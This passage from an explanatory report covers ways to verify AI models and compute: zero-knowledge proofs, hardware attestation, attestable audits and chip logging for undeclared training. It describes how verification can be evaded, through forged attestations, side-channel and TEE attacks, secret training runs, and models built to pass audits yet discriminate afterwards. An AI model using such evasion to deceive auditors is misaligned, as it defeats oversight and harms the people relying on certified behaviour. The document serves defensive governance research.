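A Prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 2 + 8x. At x = 4 this gives 34 instead of 30, so the Prover would need another false formula in step 2, and the Verifier's calculation in step 3 would almost certainly expose it. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula gives the right value only if the Verifier picks the crossing point. Real systems choose from so many numbers that this practically never happens. Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

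In a proof about M, the function depends on secret weights, so the Verifier can't do the last calculation alone. The Prover supplies the result and proves that it agrees with the commitment. Most systems also let the Prover derive the random numbers by hashing its earlier messages. The Prover can then write the whole proof without a Verifier present, and anyone can check it later.

Sumcheck alone is not zero-knowledge, because the prover's messages, which are formulas such as 2 + 7x, depend on the weights, and somebody who collected enough of them could work out the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does not prevent this leak and estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights. Zero-knowledge systems mask these messages with random values.

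### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. This arithmetic is exact, whereas graphics chips round their results. Most systems therefore convert the model into an integer version with a fixed rule for each rounding step, and prove that version's computations instead.

Working with remainders also gives the Prover a way to cheat. If p is 101, the sum 50 + 60 leaves a remainder of 9, so a Prover can claim that 50 + 60 equals 9 and still satisfy the equation. The proof must rule this out by showing that the numbers stay below p. This is easy with a very large prime, but every operation becomes slower. Solberg uses a prime close to 2³¹, which suits graphics chips but leaves little room for large sums, since the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹.

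Another difficulty is that models do more than add and multiply. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. The usual solution is a table of inputs and their correct outputs, with a proof that each pair the model used is in the table. Sable needs about 700 billion of these table lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs of training, reports that softmax took 56–64% of the proving time on four models with between one and two billion parameters. Attention compares every token with earlier ones, so the work of proving softmax grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

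### From 81 million parameters to 400 billion

Proofs have nevertheless become much faster. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that in 2024, ZKML took about an hour to prove an output of a GPT-2 model with 81 million parameters. It also reports that zkLLM, using special methods for lookups and attention, proved one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes that same year.

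Training is harder to prove because the proof also has to cover the gradients and the changes to the weights. VeriLoRA was the first system to do this for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. One step on a 13-billion-parameter model took about 250 seconds to prove. At that speed, proving a fine-tuning run of 100,000 steps would take about 289 days.

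Research in 2026 shows how much proving times depend on the hardware and the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed 104 seconds to prove GPT-2 Small on 32 processor threads, and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, with only 16 tokens of text. In *zkLLMPoT*, a 104-fold increase in model size raised the proving time for 512 tokens only 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds. These times exclude committing to the weights, which took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can work in parallel, but reports proof sizes only for small models.

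The largest model with a published proof is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Anthropic proved answers from it with FlashProve, a research prototype it released on 2 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve's usual rate is about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, partly because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

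The table compares FlashProve with Sable. The FlashProve figures come from Infobae and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the Sable figures come from Solberg.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
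| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 to 56 seconds on one core |
| Extra computing | 72 to 94 times ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times ordinary inference |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes, but not the architecture | No |

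The overheads in the table aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured against a widely used serving program on eight GPUs and Solberg measured against Sable's own engine. Both are too high to prove every answer sent to millions of customers, but proving a sample is affordable. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

The two systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default proves only one token, the highest-scoring next token after the given text. Its optional mode for whole replies applies a looser test, and it can't detect whether the provider cut a reply short. Sable proves every token and the decision to stop. Where the model samples at random, Sable also proves that the provider used the agreed seed. But a laboratory that wants to keep M secret can't use Sable as it stands.

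FlashProve's guarantees have limits too. Anthropic proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and built a slow verifier formally linked to that result. The fast verifier for everyday use is separate code that has agreed with the slow one in every test so far. Infobae also reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

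### The model in the proof and the model in use

Converting a model to integers changes some of its answers, though the model can remain about as capable. Solberg found that the integer and usual 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token at only 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. For two Qwen3 models, the conversion changed scores on exam questions and school mathematics by at most 1.7 percentage points.

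This matters if a laboratory serves the ordinary version and wants to prove an answer afterwards. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. If the versions disagreed independently at 7% of positions, a 100-token reply would match throughout with probability 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07%. To prove its answers, the laboratory would therefore have to use the integer version of M for both the safety test in March and the service in September.

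*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes proving the ordinary version instead. The provider's servers run as usual and record intermediate results. The provider then commits to these results and proves a random sample of small blocks of the computation. Each block may differ from the exact result by no more than normal rounding. Because each block starts from the recorded inputs, small differences don't build up from one layer to the next.

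The method gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. At the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens without any risk of failing the check. If at least half is wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The provider generates its own random numbers by hashing, so it can keep retrying until the samples miss the errors, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth requires 6.6 times as many samples for the same level of security.

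Song's tests raised no false alarms on honest computation, but one of the main results, a proof that took 450 seconds, is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. That proof used the fastest version of the system, and the mathematical argument that this version reveals nothing is unfinished.

### Proving a frontier training run

A full proof of M's training remains out of reach, since even VeriLoRA's single step was a small fine-tuning update. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only parts of the run that an auditor selects at random. As with replay, the laboratory repeats some steps, but the Verifier sees neither the weights nor the data. The protocol works like this:

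1. Before training, the laboratory publishes a single hash of the training specification, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the laboratory proves that it carried out a first training step on them as specified.
3. At every step of the run, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results in each layer. The laboratory adds these to a public hash chain.
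4. A device on the network hashes the data that passes between the machines. It can be a tap that the auditor installs or a network card with attestation.
5. The auditor signs the end of the chain so that the laboratory can't change it, then selects a step, an intermediate result and some random entries within that result.
6. The laboratory reruns the step from saved weights. It then proves in zero knowledge that the selected entries match the recorded roots and follow from the specification.

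The laboratory writes every record except the network device's, so without the device it could invent a consistent set of records for a training run that never took place.

Unlike earlier systems, this one would prove the rounded arithmetic that the GPUs performed. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and checks the rounding with about 90 elementary equations for each multiplication and addition. Freivalds' algorithm, the shortcut from the last section, doesn't work here because differences in rounding would make it reject honest results. Checking one large matrix multiplication in full would take about 50 trillion equations, so the auditor checks random entries instead.

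By checking 4,605 entries, the auditor would have only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of a result. The auditor is much more likely to miss an error that affects fewer entries. One layer's output in the paper's main example has about 33.6 million entries, so if the laboratory changed only one, the auditor would have a 0.014% chance of checking it.

### What the estimates leave out

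Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would slow training by about 2–10%, using the example of a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order would slow it by 1.6–8.2%, and hashing by another 0.5–1.5%. The proofs would cost about $326,000 more for 10,000 small checks, several hundred larger ones and ten checks of whole steps.

By comparison, Baker and colleagues (2025) put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at a factor of about 500,000, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Most of the improvement comes from checking only a sample of the multiplications. Checking every multiplication in one step would take more than 100,000 times as many equations. Even a sampled check of a whole step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, while the step itself costs about $1,000 if the run has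 100,000 steps.

These figures are estimates for a system nobody has built. The researchers measured the overhead of the fixed order of addition, but only for a model with seven billion parameters on eight GPUs. They say their assumed proving speed may be optimistic. The largest uncertainty is whether the method can handle backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, because nobody has proven that calculation for a full language model in a GPU's own arithmetic. The first target is a model with a million parameters, and the researchers would have to redesign the protocol if that were impossible. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, if work on 13 open problems is coordinated.

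The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, in which the data determines which parts of the model process each token. This excludes much of what leading developers do now. The paper lists DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 among frontier mixture-of-experts models. For reinforcement learning, it suggests starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers.

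Honest laboratories could also fail a check, because chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices. The researchers expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of this size and do not yet have a reliable way to tell them from tampering.

The most promising use is to enforce a limit on computing power. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A laboratory could commit to a maximum in advance, and each proof would update a running total and show that it was still below the maximum. Exceeding the limit by much would be hard to hide. If the laboratory trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the training inputs would expose this with probability

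1 − α^(−Q).

Seven checks give a 99% chance of detecting that a laboratory trained on twice the data it declared, and 49 checks give the same chance if it used 10% more than it declared. The researchers estimate that checking a computing limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. But this approach wouldn't help a Verifier who suspects that the laboratory secretly trained M on the safety-test questions. If those questions made up a millionth of the training data, it would take about three million checks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

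### Does the result still hold after the audit?

Suppose the laboratory proves in zero knowledge that M scored 99% on an accuracy test, then proves that each September answer came from the same weights. Luck and colleagues call this kind of audit cryptographic model certification. M can still perform badly in September even if all the proofs are valid, because the first proof covers only the questions in the test.

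Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that uses a model to decide claims and saves money by rejecting them. If the insurer knows the auditor's cases in advance, it could build a model that decides those cases correctly but wrongly rejects most others. Besides the inaccurate model described earlier that passed its accuracy audit, the researchers produced models that looked fair in an audit but discriminated afterwards.

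Even if a provider proves how it trained the model, it can still deceive the auditor by following the declared procedure exactly on data chosen for that purpose. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't reveal this deception.

Of the six published schemes that Luck and colleagues found at least partly open to this attack, three were clearly vulnerable. The other three weren't specified fully enough to be sure, but their designers suggested using public test data, which would make them vulnerable too. The main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary, so the gap may differ in size for a model like M. The underlying problem applies to any model, though. A familiar example is a language model trained on the questions of a public test.

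Under the remedy described earlier, the laboratory commits to M before the auditor draws fresh test questions, then proves M's score on them in zero knowledge.

The number of questions determines how much the auditor can conclude. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, n the number of questions and δ a margin for chance. The auditor accepts the model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ, and concludes that the true rate is at most t + 2δ. The probability of wrongly rejecting a good model, or of accepting one whose true rate is above t + 2δ, is at most

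2e^(−2nδ²).

With a random sample of 10,000 questions, the chance that a model's error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by more than two percentage points is at most about 0.07%. If the limit on the true error rate is 5%, the auditor accepts a model that gets up to 7% of the sample wrong and can be confident that its true error rate is no higher than 9%. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many questions for the same level of confidence.

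Proving the answers to 10,000 questions looks feasible with the newest systems. If each question takes 500 tokens, the total is five million tokens, which FlashProve could prove in about 13 hours on one GPU. Multiple-choice questions would suit its default mode, since the answer can be a single token.

The auditor needs new questions for every audit, because the laboratory learns the old ones when it proves its score. The auditor also has to limit the number of attempts. If a bad model has a 0.07% chance of passing each audit, a laboratory that may try 50 times has about a 3% chance of passing at least once.

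The method doesn't work for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. This property depends on data that the laboratory chooses, so drawing new test questions doesn't help. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, which would prevent the laboratory from secretly including copies, but leave the details to future work.

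Even for accuracy, the guarantee covers only new questions from the source the auditor used. If the auditor tested M on exam questions and customers use it to send emails, the certificate gives no assurance about the emails.

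## Can hardware vouch for what it ran?

In attestation, a chip signs a statement of which software it is running, and the Verifier believes the statement because it trusts the chip's manufacturer. This adds only a few per cent to the computing needed to produce a model's answer, while fully proving the answer takes at least 40 times as much computing as producing it, even with the fastest systems. Attestation's guarantee is less certain, however, because researchers have broken several of the protections behind such statements since 2025.

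### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Suppose the laboratory serves M from a data centre its customers have never visited. Before sending anything confidential, a customer wants to know which software the server is running. Attestation gives the answer in five steps:

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it fuses a secret key into the silicon, where software can't read it. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
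2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements. The number shows that the report is new.
4. The customer checks the signature, confirms through the certificates that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the measurements with the hashes of the software it expects.
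5. If everything matches, the customer sends its data. The laboratory can make the same check before it gives the server the key that decrypts M's weights.

An NVIDIA graphics chip (GPU) combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, and signs reports with that key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Altered firmware would therefore lead to a different signing key. A chain of five certificates connects the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

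NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that compares the reports from the GPU and the main processor with a list of known-good values, so customers don't have to do it themselves. In the standard framework for attestation on the internet, an attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party acts on the result (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026). A customer who uses NVIDIA's service is only a relying party, and depends on NVIDIA for the chip, the key and the verdict.

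The start-up measurements usually don't cover the model's weights, because the server loads them later. The measured program therefore has to hash the weights and put the result in a part of the attestation report reserved for such data. The signature then shows which program produced the hash. Someone still has to read that program to check that it hashes the weights it actually uses.

### Recording a fine-tuning run with a TPM

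A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip on the mainboards of most servers. It stores measurements in registers that software can extend but can't overwrite. Each register holds the latest value of a hash chain, like the one for an agent's log, and the chip can sign that value.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a proof of concept that uses TPMs to record fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. AICert was a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and the security company Mithril. The machine measures its firmware and system files as it boots. AICert then adds the training procedure, the data and the finished weights to the record. Anyone who has the data can hash it and check that the hash matches the record, without repeating the training.

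AICert supported only fine-tuning on publicly available data in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outside party had audited it. It also relied on a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the chip, so a Verifier would have to trust the cloud provider that runs it. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that the project doesn't yet detect poisoned data. This is more accurate than their claim that a Verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, because a hash identifies a dataset without showing whether anything in it is harmful.

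A TPM also does not protect a program after measuring it. If an administrator changes the training program in memory while it runs, the registers stay the same.

### Protecting the program while it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) closes that gap. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the cloud provider's management software. Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protected single programs and had little memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that can hold a model and everything needed to run it.

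Large language models mostly run on GPUs, which sit outside the processor's protected area. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its H100 and calls the feature confidential computing. The protected virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation, and the two then encrypt everything they send each other. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its own memory and its links to other GPUs unencrypted, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

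*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on one server with confidential computing on and off. With it on, inference was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, because the GPUs had to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchange.

Unsuitable settings raised the penalty for inference to 30–40%. One cause is that every command to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per token step, sending them one by one made the step 2.41 times as long. Bundling them into a single command reduced this to 1.04 times.

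Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but other figures are similar to theirs. NVIDIA measured slowdowns of 1.0–7.5% on a newer server, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives under 7% for a model with eight billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. It is therefore fairly well established that the slowdown is small for inference, but not for frontier training runs, which use thousands of GPUs spread over many machines. Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine. They also assumed the system was secure and measured only its speed.

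### An audit in which both sides keep their secrets

An auditor wants to hide its test questions so that the laboratory can't train M on them, and the laboratory wants to hide M's weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that does both:

1. A TEE starts from a public software image and generates a new pair of keys. It publishes an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
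2. The laboratory checks the attestation, encrypts M with the help of the public key and sends it in. The auditor does the same with its test code and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts and hashes what it has received. It then runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the measurements.
4. The test code produces a single overall result, such as a score. The TEE signs an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of M, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a transparency log.
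5. In September, another TEE loads M for customers and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. It returns each answer with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

This audit lets the auditor reuse its questions, whereas an audit in zero knowledge needs new ones every time. The auditor must also send its questions into a new TEE for each audit, so it knows how many audits have begun. If the tests of 20 and 27 February had worked this way, the laboratory could not have hidden them from that auditor, though it could still have practised on its own questions.

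The auditor shares the questions and the test code only with the regulator. The attestation shows that the agreed test ran on M, but customers have to rely on the auditor and the regulator to judge whether the test was any good.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE) without a GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic replies. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

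Schnabl and colleagues summarise the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices show that the two factors multiply. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of unprotected processor cores and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from doing without a GPU. They expected a version with confidential GPUs to have an overhead as low as five times, and the measurements on Blackwell suggest it could now be far lower.

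The compressed model also answered fewer exam questions correctly, 51.4% compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU, partly because it had a shorter context. When only a compressed copy fits in the TEE, the design includes a preparatory step in which a TEE compresses M and attests that the copy came from M. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the copy as a valid approximation to an audit of M. That is generous, because the attestation proves where the copy came from but not that it behaves like M. With enough GPU memory, the auditor can test M directly.

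### Attesting work on large datasets

In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used Intel's TDX with an H100 to attest fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and chat sessions. Their main difficulty was that training datasets are often too large for protected memory. The data then stays on an ordinary disk, where the operator could change it after the TEE has hashed it.

The system measures each record when the training program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so the system uses a multiset hash, which depends on the set of records but not on their order. In a simplified example, three records have the hashes 5, 11 and 8. These add up to 24 in any order, but if the operator replaces the last record with one whose hash is 9, the total becomes 25. Real multiset hashes use a more complicated calculation so that nobody can feasibly find different records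 with the same total.

The system's overhead was below 11% for common operations. Its stated goal was low overhead relative to confidential computing in the same environment, so this is in addition to the overhead of confidential computing itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols. The result holds only if the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as described, and it does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through patterns such as timing or memory access.

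Similar hardware could strengthen the training certificates of Liu and Sharma, since a TEE would protect the recording program as well as its keys.

### Services that publish what they run

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a large commercial use of attestation. Besides the public log of server software described earlier, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that the servers have no privileged interface through which Apple's staff could bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, and that an attacker be unable to single out particular users.

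Outsiders can check whether the software fits these descriptions. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency and downloading the programs in each release. Researchers can start a release in a virtual machine on their own Mac, run demonstration models on it and modify it to see how it works.

Businesses that buy access to models through an API get much less evidence of what ran. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none issues a certificate tying an answer to the weights that produced it. Three offered services for evaluating models, but none signed the results. Anthropic and Google do sign parts of a model's reasoning. Those signatures let the provider's own systems detect changes when a customer sends the reasoning back, but an outsider can't use them to prove which model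 wrote it.

Ansari classes certificates for individual answers as needing roughly five to ten more years of work. That may be too pessimistic, since Schnabl and colleagues designed such certificates for hardware that anyone can rent. But a provider would still have to issue them for millions of customers and for models spread over many GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes NVIDIA's system as the most relevant for AI governance, but also concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before regulators can depend on it.

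### The manufacturer, the code and the building

An attestation is only as reliable as the manufacturer's control of its keys. Anyone who obtained the key that signs the manufacturer's certificates could certify a fake chip, which could then sign any report. A foreign government might also suspect that the manufacturer had built in a weakness at its own government's request. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that security features on chips could offer the clearest view of how the chips are used, but they consider untrusted suppliers a severe problem. They call for open designs that many parties have vetted, and for a way to check that a finished chip matches its design. Countries might also have to replace insecure chips already in use.

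Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. But every additional TEE holds a copy of the model's weights and the audit questions, and a single compromised TEE could leak both.

A program with a security hole can also pass attestation, because its hash still matches the expected one. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the protection covers neither weaknesses in the application nor the network and storage outside the TEE.

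A machine's physical location matters because manufacturers designed TEEs to resist software attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that users have to assess that location separately. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys, which also let them break the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, SecurityWeek reported. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protection doesn't cover such attacks, and AMD gave the same reason for having no plans to provide a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025).

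That position is reasonable for the customers these products were made for, who fear that a hacker or a rogue administrator will get into a cloud provider's software. It is a serious problem for AI governance, because the laboratory being checked may own both the servers and the building, which would give it unlimited physical access to the chip that signs the evidence. A Verifier worried about this needs the servers kept where the laboratory can't open them unobserved.

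In 2026, researchers found further ways around the protection, and some of them don't require touching the machine:

- In January, they disclosed a flaw in AMD's processors and warned that users could no longer rely on the separation between protected machines and their host. AMD rated it as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for servers had been available since July 2025.
- In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a software-only attack that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge AMD's attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that it worked every time.
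- In August, AMD released fixes for two more attacks, for which the attacker needs control of the server's management software. It planned further firmware updates for November and December, according to The Hacker News (2026).
- In September, the same outlet reported an attack that broke both Intel's and AMD's protection.

A laboratory controls the management software on its own servers, so it already has the access that some of these attacks require. Side channels add to the risk of leaked secrets. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to one study of side channels, again placed the techniques outside what the company's product is meant to withstand.

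Verifiers can respond by refusing reports from outdated firmware, since the measurements show which version is running. This helps less with older reports. If M's audit on 1 March ran on an AMD server vulnerable to the attack disclosed in April, nobody can tell from the report alone whether it was genuine.

### Attestation, replay or proof?

The three approaches differ in where the Verifier has to place its trust.

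| | Attestation | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | About 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training, each on one server | A second run of whatever the Verifier checks | 41 to 94 times ordinary inference for a full proof |
| What the Verifier sees | Hashes and the result | The weights and, for training, the data | A commitment and the result, if the system hides the weights |
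| Who or what must be trusted | The manufacturer, the measured code and the site | The Verifier, to keep the laboratory's secrets | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
| How a cheat could succeed | An extracted key or an unpatched flaw | Changes that fit within the tolerance | A flaw in the proof system or in its software |

A Prover who evades one replay faces the same risk of detection the next time, but a laboratory that has extracted an attestation key can sign any number of false reports, and checking more of them doesn't raise the chance of catching it. The deterrence factor from the first section can't be calculated for attestation because nobody knows how likely a given laboratory is to have a working key.

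If a company wants some assurance that M is answering its requests, attestation is the only one of the three with low enough overhead to cover every answer without exposing the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing usable now, on a limited scale, for low-sensitivity computations. It expects that a scalable system for secrets that states would want to protect from each other could take a few years of intense effort. Ansari is more sceptical and finds no current method adequate against a state that runs the model itself and is determined to cheat.

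The laboratory could also combine the approaches by attesting every answer and letting a regulator replay a random sample on the regulator's own hardware. If the laboratory extracted a key and forged attestations for a substitute model, the replays could still catch it, because the forgery would not make the substitute's answers match M's. Neither check would reveal a model that the laboratory trained on undisclosed servers, because an attestation covers only the machine that signed it.

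## How can inspectors find computing that nobody declared?

The laboratory could provide a correct training transcript for M and an attestation for every answer while training a second model in a building the Verifier doesn't know about. More proofs about M wouldn't help, because they would be valid whether or not the second model exists. This is the completeness problem again, except that the record omits a data centre instead of a failed test.

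*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it has no hidden team at work. The paper proposes accounting for an input whose total amount is known and finite. If a country has a million AI chips and can show what 990,000 of them did, a secret project has to run on the other 10,000 or on chips missing from the count.

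Most proposals begin by counting chips, because chips come from a small number of factories, while data and code can be copied. Large groups of chips also need electricity, cables and staff, so the proposals use power meters, network equipment and people to find what the count misses.

### Chips that log their own work

Shavit's 2023 design is the most detailed proposal for checking what the counted chips did. It works in four steps:

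1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses the chip, saves a copy of the model weights in its memory and hashes the copy. The hash stays on the chip where only the firmware can write, or goes to a server the Verifier trusts.
2. The owner explains each hash by giving the Verifier a hashed transcript of the training run that produced those weights.
3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a register of who owns every chip. They check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering.
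4. The owner supplies the actual transcript to an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster replays parts of it to see whether they lead to the logged weights, then checks whether the run followed the rules.

The snapshots have to come at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. More frequent snapshots would make detection easier, but a training run may have to wait whenever one of its chips pauses for a snapshot.

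A large model is spread over many chips, so a snapshot of one chip contains only a slice of the model's weights. The slice is distinctive enough to tie the chip to one training run, but it doesn't show how large that run was, so the owner has to keep transcripts for small runs too. Refusing to explain a hash would count as a sign of guilt, as refusals do in a financial audit.

Inspectors have to examine the chips in person because an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the logging. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that inspectors can find afterwards. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could remove the storage drives and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

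### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates the number of inspections with this formula:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T).

The symbols mean:

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability with which the Verifier wants to catch a forbidden run.
- H is the size of run at which the rules begin to apply, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations of training).
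- a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days, and also the longest acceptable delay between the end of the run and its discovery.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so at least H/(aTC) of the owner's chips worked on it. A chip that worked on it for a whole monitoring period has at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−fTₘ). Multiplying that share by this probability gives the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The rest of the expression is the spot-check formula from the first section, solved for the number of draws, and the factor Tₘ/T spreads those draws over the length of the run.

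In one of Shavit's examples, the limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He takes this figure from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which projects the computing needed to train a language model with 280 billion parameters. The owner has 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each taking a snapshot every ten days on average. The Verifier wants a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end.

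- An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. The run therefore takes about 114,600 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year.
- Those 314 chips are 0.314% of the owner's stock.
- Each has a snapshot after 30 days with probability 1 − e⁻³, or 95%.
- One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 0.298%.
- Reaching 90% takes log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00298), or about 771 inspections over the year, which is 63 a month.

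Shavit's caption gives the length of the run, T, as 30 days, but the figure of 771 inspections matches a year-long run. A 30-day run would use about 3,820 chips and require 758 inspections, so the length of the run makes little difference to the number of inspections. Shavit found that an owner who used fewer chips for up to 100 times as long would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would get more rounds. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

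The 90% chance of finding the run applies to the whole year, while a single month's 63 inspections have only about a 17% chance. The 90% also covers only computing beyond the limit, since a snapshot taken before then doesn't show that the owner went on to break the rule. The 771 inspections are therefore enough to catch a run of twice the limit, 1.98 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To catch a run that totals 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Verifier would have to halve H, which raises the number of inspections to about 1,540.

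### What has changed since 2023

The H100 is no longer NVIDIA's newest generation, and faster chips make cheating easier to hide. With chips three times as fast, the forbidden run would need only 105 of them for a year. An owner of 100,000 chips would then face about 2,300 inspections, and an owner of a million would face about 23,000.

A government could also have several companies each contribute a few chips to a secret run. To counter this, Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock. For ten million chips three times as fast as the H100, he calculated that 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. That is manageable, but the ten million figure is a 2023 estimate, and the workload grows in proportion to the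 number of chips.

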